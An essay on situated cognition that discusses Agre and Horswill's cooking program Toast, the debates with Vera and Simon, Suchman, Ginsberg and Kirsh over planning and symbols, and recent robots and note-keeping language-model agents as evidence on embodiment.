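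A kitchen contains many objects, so the next step is to show when the cook can ignore most of them. Let π be a rule that simplifies the state of the whole kitchen, for example by keeping only the condition of one egg. The rule is what Agre and Horswill call a simple *reduction* if each action *a* in the simplified kitchen has a counterpart *a*′ in the whole kitchen, such that for every state *s*′ of the whole kitchen:

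π(*a*′(*s*′)) = *a*(π(*s*′))

In other words, acting and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then acting. Suppose there are two fresh eggs, and π keeps only the one on the left. If the cook breaks the left egg, we end up with one broken egg whether we disregard the right egg before or after the break. Because the order doesn't matter, a solution for the simplified kitchen will also work in the whole kitchen.

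Beating the egg is harder to simplify, because the cook can't do it while the whisk is dirty. Agre and Horswill let "beat" in the simplified kitchen stand for washing the whisk if necessary and then beating the egg in the full kitchen. Washing the whisk doesn't change the egg, so no progress is lost. They also prove that Toast can switch between two dishes without spoiling either, as long as the dishes use different objects and Toast keeps returning to both.

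The ten eggs in the earlier planning example have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states even without the whisk and pan, but Toast only needs to look up the next step for one egg. Its table for eggs needs three entries, one for each move along the chain. Thirty moves will cook all ten eggs, with some washing of the whisk in between. A planner using means-ends analysis would also skip nearly all of the million states, so their number overstates the work it would do. Toast's advantage is that its designers can show in advance that it needs no search.

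### Where the egg is

Toast still has to keep track of which egg it is cooking. If it turns to the toaster halfway through, it should come back to the same egg and not keep starting new ones. In one version of the program, idle eggs stay in the refrigerator, while eggs in use are on the counter or in the frying pan. To resume cooking, Toast faces its workspace and looks for an egg. Any egg it finds there must be one it has started to cook, so the program doesn't have to keep its own record of which eggs are in use.

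People use similar methods. Horswill cites research on bartenders, who use the position of a glass on the bar to track which drink they are mixing and how far along it is. Agre and Horswill cite experiments by Ballard and colleagues in which people preferred looking at a scene again to memorising it.

This kind of memory works only while everyone follows the convention. If somebody unpacks the shopping and leaves a dozen eggs on the counter, a cook who relies on the convention will start cracking them.

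### Ovens and spoons

Toast also benefits from its simulated kitchen, where an action can change only the objects it involves. For example, the cook never knocks over the milk while reaching for the butter. Polly had to cope with a real building, where it was in daily use.

Even in an orderly kitchen, some tools cause difficulties because they stay occupied. A screwdriver is free again as soon as the screw is in, but a bowl has to hold its batter until the cook is ready for it, and a burner has to stay under its pan. Agre and Horswill observe that people usually avoid this problem by owning enough bowls and pans. In the breakfast run, Toast used separate pans for the omelette and each of the two pancakes, and washed all three at the end.

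But most kitchens have only one oven. If a roast needs it at a low heat all afternoon and a loaf of bread needs it very hot at five o'clock, the cook has to work out a schedule. The proof for two dishes no longer applies, because the dishes now depend on the same object. Agre accepts this and notes that the formal analysis can be used to predict when such difficulties will arise. He and Horswill think that people do their harder thinking against a large background of familiar and generally reliable things, and don't suggest that anyone could live without ever thinking ahead.

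Agre and Horswill also assume that people use objects in customary ways, and they call this a plausible first approximation. In Toast's kitchen, a spoon can only be clean or dirty. But a person may also use a spoon's handle to pry open a lid, or use a pen to fish acorns out of an exhaust duct. Agre and Horswill left the question of how a program could model this kind of improvisation to future research.

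## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

Toast's simulated kitchen suits Agre's argument, but critics had been asking for years how widely such cases apply. Most of them wrote before his essay appeared in November 1995, in response to Pengi, Rodney Brooks's mobile robots at MIT, or the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's work on plans. All of this work belonged to situated cognition, a family of views that explain thinking together with the setting in which it occurs. The early disputes were about symbols and plans, and a later one was about whether an intelligent agent needs a body.

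### Bees and disks

Vera and Simon (1993) argued in *Situated Action* that situated cognition was not an alternative to the symbol system hypothesis, because the programs that supporters of situated cognition had built were themselves symbol systems. They counted any pattern as a symbol if it designates something and the system can tell it apart from other patterns. The pattern may stand for a cat, another symbol or an arm movement, and the agent need not be aware of it.

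By this definition, Pengi uses symbols. It represents things by their roles, such as "the bee that is chasing me", which Agre and Chapman had contrasted with the fixed names in conventional programs. Vera and Simon replied that a symbol doesn't have to designate the same object every time. If it did, "this" and "she" would not be symbols either. Vera had also helped write a program that modelled an expert player of the video game Super Mario Bros. 3. It ran on Soar, a standard symbolic system, and it too represented things by their roles, such as "closest enemy".

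Supporters of situated cognition often appealed to experience. A practised driver follows the road without thinking about the steering wheel, and so seems to deal with the road directly. Vera and Simon agreed that the driver is unaware of any intermediate steps. But the visual system has to do a great deal of work to detect a curve from the light reaching the eye before the driver can respond. The driver's action can feel direct because this work is so well practised.

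Their most detailed example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the pile from peg A to peg C, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on top of a smaller one. One strategy works from a stack of goals held in memory, and the player never has to look at the puzzle. Another relies on looking:

1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on peg C, and try to move it there.
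2. If the move is legal, make it and return to step 1.
3. If not, find the largest disk in the way, try to move it to the peg that the blocked move does not involve, and return to step 2.

With three disks, the largest can't move because the middle one is on top of it, and the middle one can't move because the smallest is on top of it. So the player moves the smallest disk to peg C and looks again. The puzzle takes seven moves. If somebody shifts a disk partway through, this player carries on from the new arrangement, while the player who works from memory no longer knows what to do. The two cooks described earlier differ in much the same way. Vera and Simon regard both strategies as ordinary symbolic programs.

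They also report that people new to the puzzle often use a version of the looking strategy and move towards the remembered one as they improve. This fits poorly with the view that planning always drops away with practice. It fits better with Chapman and Agre's argument, in a 1986 conference paper now on Chapman's website Meaningness, that abstract reasoning develops out of concrete activity.

Vera and Simon were right about Pengi, given their definition, but the definition makes the hypothesis hard to test. They were willing to count a neuron's activation as a symbol, and they thought a neural network steering a vehicle was symbolic too. Newell and Simon had presented the hypothesis as a claim that could turn out false. But if neural networks count as symbol systems, Rosenblatt's early networks are no longer a rival to the hypothesis, and it is hard to imagine what else could be one.

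Agre's programme does not require Pengi to be free of symbols, because a researcher can ask how well a program suits its surroundings whether or not it is symbolic. Vera and Simon accepted a version of one of his complaints. They wrote that early AI had paid little attention to the difference between internal and external representations, so that the disks in a Tower of Hanoi program could equally be real disks or the player's idea of them. Agre had found the same ambiguity in the named blocks of his program RA.

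The same issue of the journal *Cognitive Science* carried Agre's reply, "The Symbolic Worldview", and one from Suchman, *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). In 1996, Agre called Simon brilliant but said the debate had been frustrating. He thought Vera and Simon assumed that anyone who rejected mentalism must be a behaviourist, and that anyone who questioned their idea of scientific objectivity must be a relativist. They had indeed written that situated action bore "a striking resemblance" to behaviourism. Agre thought mentalism and behaviourism had much in common and wanted an alternative to both. He accused Vera and Simon of selective quotation and distortion, but not of bad faith.

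In a 1993 reply with the same main title, *Situated Action*, William Clancey stated the disagreement more precisely. He denied that structures in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols that people make and use, such as words on a page, but he did not reject symbolic models as a way to understand people. Brain research could help to settle his claim, whereas whether Pengi is symbolic depends mostly on how "symbolic" is defined.

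### Shooting the rapids

Vera and Simon's treatment of Suchman gives some support to Agre's complaint about selective quotation. In her Xerox research report *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) described the usual view in cognitive science that plans come before actions and prescribe them "at whatever level of detail one might imagine". She instead saw plans as resources that people draw on while working out what to do.

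Her example, in the 1987 book of the same title, is a canoeist about to run some rapids. Suchman wrote that the canoeist may study the river and choose a route, but once in the water "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on your skills. Vera and Simon answered that anyone who can't roughly follow the chosen route would be foolish to attempt the rapids. But Suchman says on the same page that the plan's purpose is to put the canoeist in the best position to use those skills. Vera and Simon acknowledge this only in a footnote, where they treat it as a retreat.

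In Vera and Simon's account, the canoeist deals with the nearest rock first and then heads back to the planned route. They add that most plans are strategies, which choose each action in the light of current information. This brings them close to Suchman, but it also stretches the word "plan" in the way Agre had objected to. The remaining question is whether canoeists do return to their route after a rock has forced them off it. Vera and Simon offer only common sense and a remark about how much of a stunt man's work is preparation, and Suchman's canoeist was also hypothetical.

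### Fruitcake and tea

An earlier dispute was about how much an agent can do by simply reacting. In 1989, *AI Magazine* (Vol. 10 No. 4) published an attack by Matthew Ginsberg on "universal plans", replies by Chapman and by Marcel Schoppers, who had coined the term, and Ginsberg's answer to both. A universal plan works like a table that lists an action for every situation, and the agent observes its situation and takes the action listed for it.

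Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that such a table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the agent's world. If thirty yes-or-no facts describe a situation, the table needs more than a billion entries. A programmer can compress some tables but not most, because there are far more possible tables than short descriptions. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to observe its situation and think before it acts. He extended the criticism to Pengi but acknowledged that Agre and Chapman expected only an approximation to a complete table.

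The argument about compression concerns all possible tables, and hardly any of those describe a place somebody might live. Toast's table for eggs stays tiny because what happens to one egg doesn't affect the others. Whether a table stays small depends on how regular the surroundings are, which is what Agre wanted researchers to study.

In his reply, Chapman denied that Pengi was a universal plan and described a similar program called Blockhead. Its task was to stack lettered blocks so that they spelled "fruitcake", which Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for a universal plan. Blockhead places a visual marker on the block it needs and runs a second marker up to the top of that stack. If both markers end on the same block, nothing is on top of it and Blockhead can move it. Otherwise, Blockhead removes the top block and checks again. It never looks up the arrangement of all the blocks. Extra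 blocks may add steps, but they don't make the procedure more complicated.

Chapman thought that in concrete activity "representation mostly just gets in the way". Vera and Simon pointed out that Blockhead's markers must themselves be internal representations, since the blocks are not physically marked. Even so, Blockhead shows that a task with an enormous number of possible arrangements may need no search. Mistakes in stacking blocks are easy to undo, because the program can always take an unwanted block off again. Ginsberg's warning applies more strongly where an early choice can spoil a later one, as when a roast and a loaf need the same oven.

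Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, looked more systematically for the limits of reaction. Kirsh, whose videotaped cook Agre later described, had submitted the paper in 1987 in response to Brooks. Brooks's robots worked in layers, without any central model of the building. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, and higher layers made it wander and explore. Kirsh asked whether 97 per cent of human activity could do without concepts. He used "concept" to mean an ability to recognise what different things have in common and to reason about it.

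Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of activity could rely on what is in view. In a jigsaw puzzle, a piece either fits or doesn't, and a correct piece never gets in the way of a later one. The player has to know what to look for but doesn't have to think ahead. Other activities depend on things that are not in view, as when people predict what others will do, prepare for events well in advance, follow new recipes, or work out how to fit another pot into a full refrigerator. Kirsh also included creative activities, such as conversation and music, in this second group.

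Serving tea combines both kinds. The host needs to see only the pot and the cup to pour and stir. But the number of cups depends on the guests, and the host has to arrange the tray so that it stays stable on the way to the parlour.

Kirsh thought that advice would be especially hard for an agent confined to its own point of view, because other people often give advice from a different one. Agre had this trouble with the "three-way fork" in his printed directions. Kirsh also noticed that the reactive approach assumes a benign world, in which an agent that takes a wrong turn can usually go back. Agre later made that assumption central to his 1997 book. But to go back, the agent has to recognise a place from the opposite side. In some places it can leave a trail of markers, but elsewhere it needs a record that does not depend on where it was standing. This is a serious difficulty for an agent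 that represents things only by their relation to what it is doing now.

Some designers combined planning with reaction. Vera and Simon describe Phoenix, a simulation of forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Reflexes moved its bulldozers away from the flames within seconds, while a planner organised work that took hours. Vera and Simon also describe Navlab, a driverless vehicle. In one version, a neural network followed the road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a planner with a map made that decision. These systems show that the combination works, but not that every simpler design would fail.

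Agre and Chapman had never ruled out planning. In the 1986 paper on Meaningness, they suggested that people plan when their routines break down or the situation becomes complicated. Chapman gives the example of coming home in winter with a load of groceries on his bicycle. About a dozen things to do occurred to him at once. He wanted to put his keys in his pocket so that he could push the bicycle inside, but he also needed them to lock the door behind him, so he pocketed them and took them out later. A couple of times the telephone rang as he came in, and the bicycle ended up on the floor with the groceries spilling out.

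Agre's essay made a similar concession about world models. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how much of life requires planning, and about whether researchers should assume the need for planning or argue for it. Nobody had measured the proportion, which depends on how one counts abilities, as Kirsh observed of the 97 per cent figure.

### With and without a body

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Hubert Dreyfus credited Agre with trying, in Pengi, to capture how people respond to the things they use without first thinking about them as objects. But every kind of object in Pengi has a fixed function, and a rule determines the response, so Dreyfus saw neither skill nor learning in it. The programmers had also decided in advance what could matter in the game, so Pengi never had to work out what was relevant in an unfamiliar situation. Toast, with its simplified spoons, is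 open to the same criticism.

Dreyfus thought that a program could find things significant as people do only if it included a model of our culture and of a body very like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains. Agre, too, had regretted that Pengi had no body, but he made no such general claim. His four studies depend at least as much on embedding as on embodiment.

Chapman later had reservations too. In 2022, he found an old letter in which Dreyfus had kindly told him and Agre that practically everything in their 1986 paper was wrong. Chapman writes that it took him at least a few years to see that Dreyfus was "entirely correct". But in a 2017 afterword, he defended the paper's general view of human beings and blamed the movement's decline mainly on personal circumstances. He may have thought the paper described everyday life correctly but proposed the wrong machinery.

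Readers have also disagreed about where Agre's work leads. In *A Debate on Strong AI critically examined*, a review of the 1997 collection, Marciszewski (1998) placed him among the contributors who thought that strong AI might succeed with suitable remedies. Agre does not address that question in his essay. Masís argues that no program could capture the openness of human existence as Heidegger described it. Success at practical tasks could not refute this, because Masís's claim is about what it is to exist as a person.

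Whether an agent needs a body to perform well is easier to investigate, and AI systems of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence. They include several robots that go well beyond Polly. The company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that its robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training. The robot used a learned policy, a trained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and it chose the next subtask in words before moving. Kirsh had worried that a robot tuned to the red streak on a drink can would have learned nothing useful about coffee cups. Training on varied examples has eased that problem, though the network learns its own representations in the process.

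Other robots use world models. Assran and colleagues, in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot arm used the model to predict the results of possible movements and choose among them, and it picked up and placed objects in laboratories that were new to it. This supports Nilsson's case for prediction. It is also compatible with Agre's view, since he conceded that some robots might benefit from world models and the arm replanned as it went along.

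Agents based on language models have no physical bodies, but they share part of what Agre and Horswill meant by embodiment, because their working memory is limited and they see only the files or screens they have opened. Many write plans and notes to make up for this. In *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), Anthropic described its model Claude playing a Pokémon game and keeping notes on its objectives, the areas it had explored and the tactics that had worked. When its working memory was cleared, it read the notes and continued. A plan of this kind is a resource in Suchman's sense, because the agent consults it but still has to decide what to do next.

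Notes can serve other agents too. For *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built a simulated world in which language-model agents have to gather energy and eventually die. The agents can leave written artifacts that outlast them. The researchers found that later agents built on these texts, and also observed cooperative norms and a division of labour. They point out that the models in such systems usually do not change during a run, so any lasting increase in complexity has to come from the shared surroundings. Hammond and Converse described agents that maintain helpful regularities, and the agents in *TerraLingua* create many of these regularities in writing.

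Claude can play Pokémon without a body, which counts against the idea that intelligence requires one. Someone who holds that idea could reasonably answer that the model learned from text by people who have bodies, but they would be conceding that the agent itself doesn't need one.

Claude and the agents in the simulated world relied on text stored outside themselves, which fits Agre's view that performance depends on the agent and its surroundings together. But none of these projects was designed to test Agre's claims. A researcher could test them by keeping the model fixed, changing one feature of its surroundings at a time, and recording what the model then had to work out for itself.
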